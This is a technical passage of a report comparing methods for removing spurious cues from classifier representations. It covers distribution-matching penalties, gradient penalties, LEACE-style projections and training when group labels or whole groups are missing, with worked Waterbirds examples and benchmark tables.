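If the label causes the input, the prediction must be independent of the cue within each class. This is the case in MultiNLI, where crowdworkers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. If the input causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the required independence depends on why the cue and the label are correlated. If a common cause produces the correlation, the prediction must be independent of the cue overall. If the correlation comes from how the sample was selected, and is otherwise purely spurious, the prediction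 must again be independent of the cue within each class.

For the common-cause case, suppose that books attract both more positive reviews and more helpful votes than other products. Among reviews with many votes, the negative ones are then less likely to have gained votes by being about books, so they are probably better written than the positive ones. A classifier that judged only the writing would give the two kinds of review different average scores within the helpful class, and within-class matching would penalise it for that.

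By this reasoning, group means should be matched within classes on Waterbirds, because the bird and the background together determine the picture. The right choice for CivilComments is less clear, because its raters read each comment before labelling it. If a common cause links demographic mentions to toxicity in that dataset, a spurious direction averaged within classes is also questionable.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews. In one experiment they marked the words "the" and "a" in a way that correlated with the review's score. After training with the within-class penalty, switching the marks changed 1.4% of the predicted labels. The lowest figure with the whole-domain penalty was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty reduced accuracy. On more natural data where the label causes the text, the whole-domain penalty made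 the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. When readers' votes were the label, the whole-domain penalty gave better accuracy than the within-class penalty when the correlations changed, as the theory predicts.

On MultiNLI, the within-class penalty clearly raised worst-group accuracy, while the whole-domain penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the within-class penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every input, which gives a worst-group accuracy of zero. The independence is also necessary but not sufficient for the cue to have no effect on the scores, because two groups can have the same distribution of scores even if changing the cue would raise some individual scores and lower others.

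### Weighting before matching

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, compare whole domains but first remove the correlation between class and domain. They give each example the weight

$$u(y,d)=\frac{P(y)\,P(d)}{P(y,d)}$$

in both the classification loss and the MMD. In Waterbirds, the weights are about 14.7 for waterbirds on land, 5.2 for landbirds on water, 0.78 for landbirds on land and 0.27 for waterbirds on water (own calculation). After weighting, 23% of the pictures in each domain show waterbirds, so the difference between the domain means is

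$$0.23\,\big[\mu(+,W)-\mu(+,L)\big]+0.77\,\big[\mu(-,W)-\mu(-,L)\big].$$

Under additivity, this equals $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$. If additivity fails, opposite shifts in the two classes can cancel, at least with a linear kernel. Matching within each class instead would penalise both shifts.

Makar and colleagues prove that an unweighted MMD penalty leads to biased estimates. Weighting alone would be enough with unlimited data, but it makes small-sample estimates noisy, since the 56 waterbirds on land carry 17% of the total weight (own calculation). The penalty reduces this noise by narrowing the range of classifiers that training can choose from. In a linear model, it limits the inner product between the model's weight vector and the difference between the domain means. The same inner product appears in $s$.

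They also prove a guarantee for the case where the representation fully determines the label. If the weighted MMD is at most $\tau$ and the set of functions meets a further technical condition, then changing the correlation between class and domain raises the expected loss by less than $2\tau$. The guarantee does not cover the Gaussian running example, because some birds' embeddings do not fully determine their label.

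The MMD on training data tends to underestimate the true MMD. Makar and colleagues therefore compute it on validation folds, discard every model whose value differs significantly from zero, and choose the most accurate of the rest. But with few minority examples, this test can easily miss a real difference and keep a model that still relies on the cue. The weights also require some examples of every group.

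### The MMD baseline

Park and colleagues include a method called MMD in their comparison with SCER. They took the MMD results from Yang and colleagues, except those for ColorMNIST.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | MMD, worst group | MMD, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 83.9% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 24.4% | 92.5% |
| MetaShift | 82.6% | 85.9% | 89.4% |
| ColorMNIST, 80% agreement | 30.9% | 27.5% | 41.7% |

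The gain of 15 points on Waterbirds and the loss of 38 on CelebA are hard to interpret without knowing what the method matched. Both papers describe it as aligning feature distributions, but neither specifies whether it does so within classes. Park and colleagues list it among the methods that use no group labels in training, but Yang and colleagues state that all methods of this family need them.

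If the method matched men and women regardless of hair colour, it would have penalised the hair signal, because blond hair is rarer among the men in CelebA. If it matched within classes, it would have had to estimate the distribution for blond men from, on average, less than one example per batch. The tuning may also have contributed. Park and colleagues list one setting for MMD, searched between 0.1 and 10. If that setting is the strength of the penalty, the search could not set it to zero, which would have given ERM. The CelebA result is therefore weak evidence against within-class mean matching.

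### Penalising gradients

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, leave the features alone and change how the rest of the network responds to them. Their method is Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC). It takes a direction $h$ for the cue in some hidden layer, freezes that layer and everything below it, and fine-tunes the layers above with the extra loss

$$L_{\text{RR}}(x)=\big(\nabla_a\tilde f(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2,$$

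where $a(x)$ is the hidden layer's output and $\tilde f$ is the part of the network above it. The gradient measures how much the score would change if the activations moved slightly along $h$. Freezing is necessary because $h$ would become outdated if the features moved.

For a linear head, $\tilde f(a)=\beta^\top a+\beta_0$ and the gradient is $\beta$ for every example. The penalty becomes $(\beta^\top h)^2$, and with $h=\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ it equals $s^2\,\beta^\top\Sigma\beta$. Squaring pulls the reliance towards zero from either side, so a stronger penalty does not by itself cause overcorrection. Unlike $s$, the penalty depends on the scale of the head's scores. Halving the head's weights and constant cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing any prediction, although the classification loss counteracts this shrinkage because it is lower when scores are confident. This dependence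 on scale may be one reason the best penalty strength varied so widely. It was $10^8$ for one network and $5\times10^{11}$ for another on the same data.

In deeper layers, the gradient differs from one example to the next, and it describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose the background coordinate averages −1.5 on land and 1.5 on water, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. A score that rises by 1 for each unit of this coordinate has a penalty of 1. A nonlinear score could rise by 3 between −0.5 and 0.5, where hardly any examples lie, and stay flat elsewhere. Its average penalty would be about 0.004, but changing the background from land to water would still raise the average score by 3 (own calculation). Comparing $\tilde f(a)$ with $\tilde f(a+h)$ for a full-sized $h$ would detect this.

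With several classes, Dreyer and colleagues multiply each class score by a random sign before adding the scores and taking the gradient. For a linear head, the expected penalty is then $\sum_j(\beta_j^\top h)^2$. Without the random signs it would be $\big(\sum_j\beta_j^\top h\big)^2$, which is zero for two classes with opposite weight vectors, however strongly both rely on the cue (own calculation). The method can also penalise only one class. In an experiment with timestamps on ImageNet photographs, this let the network ignore timestamps when recognising a tench, a fish, but still use related features to recognise digital clocks.

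The experiments covered four cues. Three were artificial: extra brightness in X-rays of hands, a nearly invisible message in pictures of skin lesions (the ISIC dataset), and the timestamps. The fourth was the collars in CelebA, which tend to appear with dark hair. The direction was, up to scale, the difference in mean activations between examples of a single class with and without the cue. The table gives accuracy on test images that all contain the cue, first for ordinary fine-tuning and then for RR-ClArC. This is not worst-group accuracy, so the figures are not comparable with those for SCER.

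| Cue | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 | Largest loss on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 49.8% → 77.7% | 46.3% → 74.2% | 44.3% → 70.3% | 4.0 points |
| Hidden message | 34.9% → 57.0% | 56.8% → 71.2% | 62.9% → 75.6% | 5.5 points |
| Timestamp | 43.5% → 62.6% | 52.9% → 64.0% | 53.2% → 70.8% | 0.2 points |
| Collar | 82.8% → 92.6% | 58.3% → 75.3% | 58.3% → 77.6% | 4.6 points |

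RR-ClArC matched or beat the competing methods in all twelve cases, though some margins were smaller than the standard errors. Its clearest advantage over penalties on pixel gradients was for brightness and the hidden message. Those penalties need a mask marking where the cue is, and for these two cues the mask would cover the whole image. For VGG-16, RR-ClArC added about 20% to the training time, compared with 73% for the pixel penalty.

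A separate test measured the share of images with the cue whose gradient along $h$ was positive, with 0.5 as the ideal. This is a poor measure for a linear head, because all examples have the same gradient, so the share is 0 or 1 even if the head barely relies on the cue. The size of the gradient is more informative. For the hidden message in ResNet-18, the share fell only from 1.00 to 0.76, while the average gradient size fell by a factor of about 74.

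The losses on clean images probably arise because the cue shares directions with useful features. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) found that cue directions were very similar to class directions in FunnyBirds, an artificial dataset, where suppressing the cue pushed examples across the decision boundary. Dreyer and colleagues also found that as the penalty grew stronger, accuracy on images with the cue rose and then fell.

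### Penalising norms without a direction

*Elastic Representation* (2025) proposes ElRep, a penalty that doesn't require a spurious or core direction. It stacks the embeddings of many examples into a matrix and penalises two of the matrix's norms. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, which measure how much the embeddings vary along each main direction. Penalising it tends to remove weak directions altogether. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and penalising it shrinks strong directions more evenly. The combination resembles the elastic net, a regression method that applies two similar penalties to the weights.

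In the paper's experiments, the combination usually gave higher worst-group accuracy than either norm alone. On CelebA, a single norm sometimes did worse than ERM. ElRep also did better on the worst group than weight decay, which penalises the network's weights instead of its embeddings. Gains for the worst group usually came with some loss of average accuracy.

ElRep uses no domain labels, but it is added to other training methods, and Park and colleagues combined it with GroupDRO, which needs them. The penalty does not distinguish spurious features from core ones, so its effect depends on their relative strength. In the running example at 95% agreement, the strongest direction in the embeddings is a mixture of bird and background, proportional to (1.35, 2.11). If the nuclear norm removed the weaker direction completely, only this mixture would remain, and the minority error would be 76.6%,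 compared with 61.9% for ERM (own calculation). The penalty is more likely to help when the spurious cue is the weaker signal.

### Requirements and failures

| Penalty | What it needs | What it changes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class mean matching | Class and domain labels, and examples of every group | Features | Rescaling can satisfy it; it misses cues that leave the means unchanged |
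| Within-class MMD with a Gaussian kernel | The same, and a kernel width | Features | Noisy for small groups; too much strength erases the class signal |
| Whole-domain MMD | Domain labels | Features | Pushes against the core direction if class and domain are correlated, unless a common cause explains the correlation |
| Weighted MMD | Class and domain labels, and no empty group | Features and head | A few rare examples carry much of the weight |
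| RR-ClArC | A cue direction and frozen lower layers | Layers above the direction | Suppresses useful features that share the direction; nonlinear layers can hide reliance |
| ElRep | No direction or domain labels of its own | Features | Can remove the core signal if the cue is stronger |

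## Removing the spurious direction by projection

A penalty discourages the head from relying on the spurious direction. A projection deletes that direction from the embeddings, so no linear head can rely on it at all. The procedure leaves the feature extractor untouched:

1. Run the training examples through the frozen extractor, and estimate the spurious direction $v$ from the within-class differences between group means.
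2. Replace each embedding $z$ with $Pz$, where

$$P=I-\frac{v\,v^\top}{v^\top v}.$$

3. Refit the head on the projected embeddings, and apply $P$ to every new embedding before it reaches the head.

This $P$ is an *orthogonal projection*, which subtracts the component of $z$ along $v$ and keeps everything perpendicular to $v$. For several spurious directions, it becomes $I-VV^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. Applying $P$ to a new example doesn't require its domain label. Since $\beta^\top Pz=(P\beta)^\top z$, we can also apply $P$ once to the weight vector and leave new embeddings unchanged. The refitted head has the lowest training loss among all heads with $\beta^\top v=0$. On frozen embeddings, a head trained with a penalty on $(\beta^\top v)^2$ approaches this same head as the penalty's strength goes to infinity.

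Projection is better than a penalty when a team cannot retrain the extractor, perhaps because it only buys access to the embeddings or because other classifiers share them. Projection also has no strength setting to tune, which helps when the validation set contains few minority examples. A penalty is better when the cue is partly legitimate or the extractor can be trained.

### Which direction to remove

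We calculated the numbers for the running example and the other constructed examples in this section. For the table, we assumed that the background matches the bird 95% of the time and that the head is refitted by ERM on unlimited data.

| Direction removed | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 61.9% |
| Within-class difference, (0, 3) | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Raw domain difference, (1.8, 3) | 46.6% | 5.2% |
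| Within-class difference, estimated with an error of 50 degrees | 6.7% | 48% |

Removing (0, 3) leaves only the bird coordinate, so the refitted head is (1, 0). Removing the raw difference makes the refitted head proportional to (5, −3), like the head in the previous section that gave both domains the same average score. The average error rises from 6.8% to 44.5%.

The last row uses the noisy estimate from the extended example with 2,048 dimensions. Most of the background signal survives the projection, and the refitted head uses it again. A team should therefore measure $s$ on held-out data after the projection, even though the inner product with the estimated direction is exactly zero.

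### ISR-Mean: class means across environments

With more than two domains, the spurious features may occupy several dimensions. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) propose ISR-Mean for this case in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*. The method computes the mean embedding of one class in each domain, subtracts the average of these means from each, and applies principal component analysis. Directions with positive eigenvalues count as spurious because the class mean varies across domains along them. The method then fits an ordinary linear classifier using only the directions with zero eigenvalues.

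The guarantee assumes a linear Gaussian model. In environment $e$, an example of class $y=\pm1$ has $d_c$ invariant features with mean $y\mu_c$ and $d_s$ spurious features with mean $y\mu_e$. An invertible matrix mixes them into the observed vector. Suppose there are at least $d_s+1$ environments, none of the vectors $\mu_e$ is an affine combination of the others (a weighted sum with weights adding to one), and each environment has unlimited data. Then exactly $d_c$ eigenvalues are zero, and the classifier fitted to the data projected onto their eigenvectors is the best one that uses only invariant features.

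Five spurious dimensions therefore require six environments. In the simulations closest to this model, with $d_s=5$ and 10,000 examples per environment, ISR-Mean matched the ideal classifier once it had more than five environments. Waterbirds has only two environments, so the two class means give a single difference and ISR-Mean removes one direction. If waterbirds are the chosen class, this direction is the background difference among waterbirds. In the running example it is (0, 3), and the error is again 15.9% in every group. One cannot tell from the eigenvalues whether more spurious directions exist, because with two environments all but one are always zero.

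The model also violates additivity. Changing the environment shifts the two classes in opposite directions, since their spurious means are $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$. The class average that defines $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ would therefore be zero, and the whole effect would appear in the interaction. ISR-Mean avoids this cancellation because it uses only one class, and projecting out a line removes shifts in both directions along it. But if the two classes shift along different lines, removing the direction found from one class does not fully remove the other's shift.

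*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) extends the method to use all $k$ classes, which reduces the number of environments required to roughly $d_s/k+1$. The extra classes reduce this number only if their means shift in different directions. Under additivity, the means all shift in the same way, so the extra classes reduce the noise but add no new directions.

Wang and colleagues also tested ISR-Cov, which finds spurious directions from the difference between two environments' covariances. They replaced the last layer of trained networks with each method's classifier and averaged over ten runs. These are the worst-group accuracies:

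| Dataset | Training of the network | Original head | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 88.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| MultiNLI | GroupDRO | 78.4% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

The gains are large for ERM networks and small for GroupDRO networks. ISR-Cov's advantage on ERM networks suggests that differences between means capture only part of the cue, which is consistent with the earlier evidence against a shared covariance. Domain labels also improved the results in every column, because they were used to stop training at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

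A second experiment used frozen embeddings from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, so it is closer to the case where nobody can retrain the extractor. ISR-Mean raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 53.0% to 71.8%. Reweighting the groups alone reached 82.5%, and adding ISR-Mean raised that to 85.1%. Reweighting is therefore also worth trying when the labels for a projection are available. In a separate test on ERM networks, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% when only 10% of the training examples had domain labels.

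### Mean Projection and the theorem behind LEACE

Language model researchers also use projection to remove attributes such as gender from embeddings. *Null It Out* (2020) uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe for the attribute, projects out the probe's weight vector, and repeats both steps on the resulting embeddings. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) replaces the loop with one step, *Mean Projection*, which projects out the difference $w=\mu^+-\mu^-$ between the average embeddings with and without the attribute. An attribute with $n$ values needs $n-1$ such projections.

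In one comparison, on embeddings of 7,500 masculine and 7,500 feminine English words, a single Mean Projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling them apart to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to do the same. Mean Projection also disturbed the embeddings less, changing 8 of 120 nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words, while INLP changed 43. A small neural network could still recover gender with 81.6% accuracy after Mean Projection and 85.0% after INLP, so neither method is enough if nonlinear layers follow the projection.

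*LEACE* explains why one step suffices for linear predictors. Let $X$ be an embedding with a finite mean, and let $Z$ be an attribute with finitely many values, each with positive probability. The theorem states that the following conditions are equivalent:

- For every non-negative loss that is convex in the prediction, no linear predictor $b+WX$ of $Z$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant.
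- The mean of $X$ is the same for every value of $Z$.
- Every coordinate of $X$ has zero covariance with the indicator of every value of $Z$.

The first condition is *linear guardedness*, and equal means imply it. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every embedding with the mean for its attribute value cannot increase the expected convex loss of a linear predictor. If all the means are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every example, so the original predictor was no better than a constant. Conversely, if a constant is optimal for cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the weights is zero at that constant. This gradient is proportional to the differences between the means, so the means must be equal.

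An affine map $r(x)=Px+b$ achieves linear guardedness exactly when $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the cross-covariance of the embedding and the attribute. When the attribute has two values whose mean embeddings differ by $\delta$, this condition reduces to $P\delta=0$, which Mean Projection satisfies.

The theorem is about expected convex loss, and other measures can still detect a difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points this out for AUROC, the chance that a random example with the attribute scores higher than a random example without it. Suppose every picture on land scores 0, while 90% of the pictures on water score 1 and the rest −9. Both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9, and a threshold at 0.5 identifies the background with 95% accuracy if the backgrounds are equally common. Haghighatkhah and colleagues similarly warn that a few outliers can pull a mean away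 from most of the points.

### Orthogonal and oblique projection

The condition $P\delta=0$ fixes what the map deletes, its *kernel*, but leaves open where the remaining embeddings lie, its *range*. LEACE chooses the range that changes the embeddings least in mean squared distance. Write $S$ for the covariance of all embeddings around their common mean, and assume that it is invertible. For a two-valued attribute, the formula becomes

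$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top S^{-1}(x-\mathbb{E}X)}{\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

Mean Projection and LEACE both subtract a multiple of $\delta$ from $x$. Mean Projection computes the multiple from $\delta^\top x$, while LEACE computes it from $\delta^\top S^{-1}x$. The factor $\delta^\top S^{-1}$ has the form of the probe weights discussed earlier, and $S^{-1}$ corrects for correlations between coordinates. LEACE is therefore generally an *oblique projection*, which moves points along $\delta$ onto a subspace that need not be perpendicular to $\delta$.

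For example, let the bird and the background be independent and each equal to +1 or −1. The first coordinate of the embedding is the bird, and the second is the sum of the bird and the background. The mean difference between backgrounds is (0, 2). An orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE subtracts only the background, with a mean squared change of 1, so the second coordinate becomes another copy of the bird. A head trained before the projection that read only the second coordinate would be useless after the orthogonal projection and perfect after LEACE. A refitted head would be perfect in both cases, because it could use the first coordinate.

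Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove in general that if two projections have the same kernel, a linear model refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after either one, provided that the loss has a unique minimum. The choice between Mean Projection and LEACE then makes no difference in the procedure at the start of this section. It can matter if the refit uses regularisation or the old head is kept. The result also doesn't apply when a head can separate the training data perfectly, because the logistic loss then has no minimum. Networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds come close to that case.

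The difference between LEACE and an orthogonal projection can be large when later layers stay frozen. The experiments in *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information before every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection, although the orthogonal version also lacked LEACE's correction for the overall mean. Removing random directions had no visible effect.

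### Guarding overall or within classes

These erasers normally equalise the attribute's pooled means, which is the wrong target for a spurious cue. In the running example at 95% agreement, applying LEACE to plain background labels removes (1.8, 3) and leads to the same 46.6% error. The projected means of the two backgrounds are equal overall but still 1.5 units apart within each class. After the correct projection, which removes (0, 3), a probe can still predict the background with 81% accuracy because the bird type is correlated with it. A pooled probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the projection succeeded.

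*Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes these two targets and contrasts global erasure with a constraint within each class of the main task. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already used within-class directions in one of their experiments, on predicting people's occupations from short biographies. They computed a separate gender difference for each of 28 occupations. On BERT embeddings, their method reduced the gender gap in correct predictions by 52%, compared with 64% for INLP, at similar accuracy.

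*LEACE* reports a related experiment on biographies, with pooled gender labels. Erasure lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in the share of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the occupation classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. A likely reason is that the refitted classifier can use the gender differences that remain within occupations.

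### The objection: removal damages the main task

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that removal can destroy information the main task needs whenever the class and the attribute are correlated. Their proof assumes conditions that favour the probe, in which some coordinates contain only the attribute, the others contain only the main task, and the attribute's coordinates predict it perfectly. Even then, a maximum-margin probe, which separates the attribute's two values by the widest possible gap, puts weight on the main-task coordinates if they help separate the examples nearest the boundary.

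Take four birds, with the bird coordinate first and the background coordinate second:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | (−1, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| **Waterbird** | (1, −3) | (1, 1) |

The sign of the second coordinate always gives the background. A probe with weights (0, 1) has a margin of 1, but one with weights (1, 1) has a margin of 1.41, so training leads to the second probe. Projecting out (1, 1) sends the waterbird on water and the landbird on land to the same point. INLP's first step therefore erases the class information for the two majority groups, and later projections cannot restore it.

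The within-class mean difference avoids this problem. It is (0, 4) for both birds, so removing it leaves the bird coordinate intact. The objection still applies if the direction is impure, as in the earlier example of ducks and gulls, because the projection then removes part of the class signal.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested the argument on trained networks, starting with "clean" classifiers. They trained each one on data with a single value of the attribute, so learning to use the attribute would not help, and then applied INLP with the head frozen. A good removal method should have left these classifiers unchanged. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the attribute, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation between class and attribute that they tried, except zero. On two datasets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the attribute, accuracy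 fell below 60%.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. In an artificial text task where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, the main task's accuracy began to drop after a few rounds of removal. By then, changing the attribute moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before removal. This is strong evidence against repeated probe-based removal with a frozen head, but the experiment did not test a single projection of within-class means.

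They also propose a spuriousness score for the result, $|1-A/A^*|$, where $A$ is the classifier's accuracy on the minority groups and $A^*$ is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same groups. The score can miss overcorrection because it ignores accuracy on the majority groups. In the running example, it is 0.55 for the ERM head but only 0.13 for the head (5, −3), which gets nearly half of the majority examples wrong. Reporting accuracy on all four groups would reveal these errors.

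### Estimating both subspaces together

One way to avoid mistaking core directions for spurious ones is to estimate both at the same time. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) introduces JSE, which fits two logistic regressions together, one for the class and one for the cue, and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. JSE's inner loop finds core directions and projects them out until none remain, so that the next spurious direction cannot contain them. The outer loop then stores that spurious direction, projects it out of the original embeddings and starts again.

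A statistical test determines when to stop removing directions. To count as spurious, a direction must predict the cue better than chance and better than it predicts the class. INLP uses only the first criterion, so it can remove a direction that mostly describes the bird. The test uses a weighted average of the losses over the four groups.

The experiments varied the strength of the spurious correlation in the training data and tested on data without it, with five runs for each real dataset. On simulated data, Waterbirds and CelebA, JSE was more accurate than INLP, LEACE and two adversarial methods, especially when the correlation was strong. On MultiNLI, where the spurious cue was two exclamation marks after the second sentence, JSE did about as well as LEACE and the better adversarial method. In a test like those of Kumar, Tan and Sharma, which used a clean BERT classifier, only JSE caused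 no loss of accuracy.

With three competing methods, INLP, LEACE and the better adversarial method, the classifiers did much worse on common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on rare ones. Based on the running example, we would expect this pattern from removing a raw direction.

JSE's main assumption is that the core and spurious subspaces are perpendicular. A projection based on group means does not need this assumption, but it loses core signal when the subspaces are not perpendicular. If the spurious direction in the running example kept its length of 3 but made an angle of 45 degrees with the core direction, removing it would shorten the core direction from 2 to 1.41. The error would be 24.0% in every group. No linear head could do better on the worst group, so the loss comes from the embeddings rather than the method.

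### Preserving the covariance with the class

A second reply is to keep removing the whole attribute direction but protect the class in choosing the range. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters call their method SPLINCE (an early version spells it SPLICE). It finds the projection that changes the embeddings least while satisfying

$$P\Sigma_{XZ}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY},$$

where $Y$ is the class label. The first constraint is LEACE's, and the second keeps the covariance between embedding and class exactly as it was. A solution exists as long as no direction belongs to both covariances. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives the constraints of LEACE and SPLINCE as special cases of one framework based on covariances.

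SPLINCE can help when the classifier keeps its original head or gets a new one trained with regularisation. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters report that, on biographies and a benchmark of gendered pronouns, it removed the attribute with less damage to the main task than earlier methods. They also prove that it has no advantage over LEACE when the head is refitted without regularisation.

Preserving a covariance also doesn't guarantee preserving accuracy. In the 45-degree example, SPLINCE would keep the core difference at length 2 but stretch the noise by a factor of 1.41, so the error would still be 24.0%. In the original running example, with plain labels at 95% agreement, SPLINCE removes (1.8, 3) and preserves the raw class difference, (2, 2.7). The resulting head has the same 46.6% majority error. Weighting the four groups equally before computing both covariances corrects this, because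 it makes $\Sigma_{XZ}$ proportional to $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ and $\Sigma_{XY}$ proportional to $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. SPLINCE then removes the spurious difference and preserves the core difference.

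## Working with missing group labels or empty groups

Estimating the directions from group means requires a domain label for each example and some examples from every group. Either can be missing without the other. A hospital may know which scanner took each X-ray but have no X-rays of sick patients from one of the scanners. A photo collection may contain all four combinations of bird and background but have no background labels. If a group is empty, we have to work out what the remaining means can determine. Missing labels mean that someone has to guess the groups, and wrong guesses distort the means. The figures below for the running example and its variants were calculated for this report.

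### Which groups are enough

Under additivity, the four group means depend on only three vectors: their average $m$, the core direction and the spurious direction. Any three group means therefore determine both directions and the fourth mean. Suppose the running example has no waterbirds on land. The landbirds still give the spurious direction, (−1, 1.5) − (−1, −1.5) = (0, 3), and the pictures on water still give the core direction, (1, 1.5) − (−1, 1.5) = (2, 0). The additivity formula given earlier then gives the missing mean, (1, 1.5) + (−1, −1.5) − (−1, 1.5) = (1, −1.5), which is correct. The estimates also lose little precision. In the 2,048-dimensional version with the group sizes of Waterbirds, the noise in the spurious direction has length 3.4 without the 56 waterbirds on land and 3.5 with them, because such a small group adds mostly noise to an equally weighted average.

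With one group mean missing, nobody can test additivity, because the interaction depends on all four means. In the altered example from the section on assumptions, where the background shifts the two classes differently, the same formula puts the missing mean at (2.5, −1.5), but the true mean is (0.5, −1.5). The spurious direction from landbirds alone is (−1, 3), and a head orthogonal to it is (3, 1). With the threshold at the average of the three known means and the predicted one, the expected error is 7.7% in every group, but the true error on waterbirds on land is 68.2%.

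The two majority groups alone are not enough to separate the core direction from the spurious one. Their means are (1, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5), and the difference, (2, 3), is the sum of the two directions. That sum could be (2, 0) for the bird plus (0, 3) for the background, the reverse, or any other pair of vectors that adds up to it. The head (1, 0) has an error of 15.9% on the minority groups in the first case and 84.1% in the second, although the training data are identical. Park and colleagues state their theorem in this limit. ERM depends only on the sum, so the theorem can describe its error on the unseen groups, but the data do not determine the two directions separately. Penalizing one of them requires examples from at least one minority group, or information from elsewhere.

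With more classes and domains, consider a graph with a node for each class and each domain, and an edge between a class and a domain if their group has examples. Additivity determines all the missing means if this graph is connected, which requires at least $m+k-1$ nonempty groups for $m$ classes and $k$ domains.

### Training without one of the groups

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) applies the same arithmetic to whole distributions. It assumes that each group's log-density is the sum of a class term and a domain term, up to a constant. For Gaussian groups with a shared covariance, this is equivalent to assuming that the means are additive (own calculation). The log-density of waterbirds on land then follows from those of the other three groups, with coefficients +1, +1 and −1, as in the formula above. The paper also proves that extrapolation is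 impossible for groups that no such combination reaches, including both minority groups when only the majority groups are present.

CRM trains a classifier to predict class and domain together. Each group's score is the sum of a class term, a domain term, the logarithm of the group's share of the data and a constant for that group. After training, CRM sets the shares equal, computes the constant for the empty group from an average over the training examples, and adds up the probabilities of the groups in each class. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy falls from 78.7% to 55.7% if CRM keeps the constants from training.

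To test it, Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training and validation data, but not from the test data. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the choice of removed group.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | CRM | GroupDRO with all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 67.8% | 81.8% | 91.0% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 63.8% | 73.4% | 80.7% |
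| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 34.3% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 61.6% | 67.9% | 64.7% |

When a group had no training examples, GroupDRO did no better than ERM on Waterbirds, because it could not raise that group's weight. A simpler method, which corrects the scores for group frequencies, reached 75.5% on Waterbirds, close to CRM, but only 57.4% on CelebA.

Park and colleagues ran a similar test of SCER on ColorMNIST. One class had 15,249 training images, all in its usual colour. The other class had 11,751 in its usual colour and 3,000 in the other colour. This is the three-group case, in which both directions remain identifiable. SCER averages the colour difference over classes, so the class with the empty group presumably drops out of the average.

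| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.7 ± 5.4% | 52.9% |
| LISA | 13.5 ± 11.0% | 49.5% |
| GroupDRO | 44.1 ± 6.2% | 53.6% |
| SCER | 59.6 ± 1.0% | 65.3% |

The wrong labels in ColorMNIST limit accuracy to about 75%, so SCER achieves much of the possible accuracy. It does slightly better here than with all four groups at 99% agreement, where it reaches 56.0%. This fits the argument above, because 3,000 examples of one minority group give a better estimate of the colour direction than about 300 split between two minority groups.

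The experiment is easier than a real project with an empty group in two ways. First, Park and colleagues choose settings and checkpoints by worst-group accuracy on validation data that probably include the omitted group, since they describe the data as evenly balanced. Second, the training set still contains images like the omitted ones. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the colours, about 2,900 training images show the missing combination of digit and colour under the other class label (own calculation).

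### Inferring domains from a classifier's errors

If the domain labels are missing, one can guess them from the mistakes of an ordinary classifier, which fall mostly on the minority groups if it relies on the background. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, turn this into a method called EIIL:

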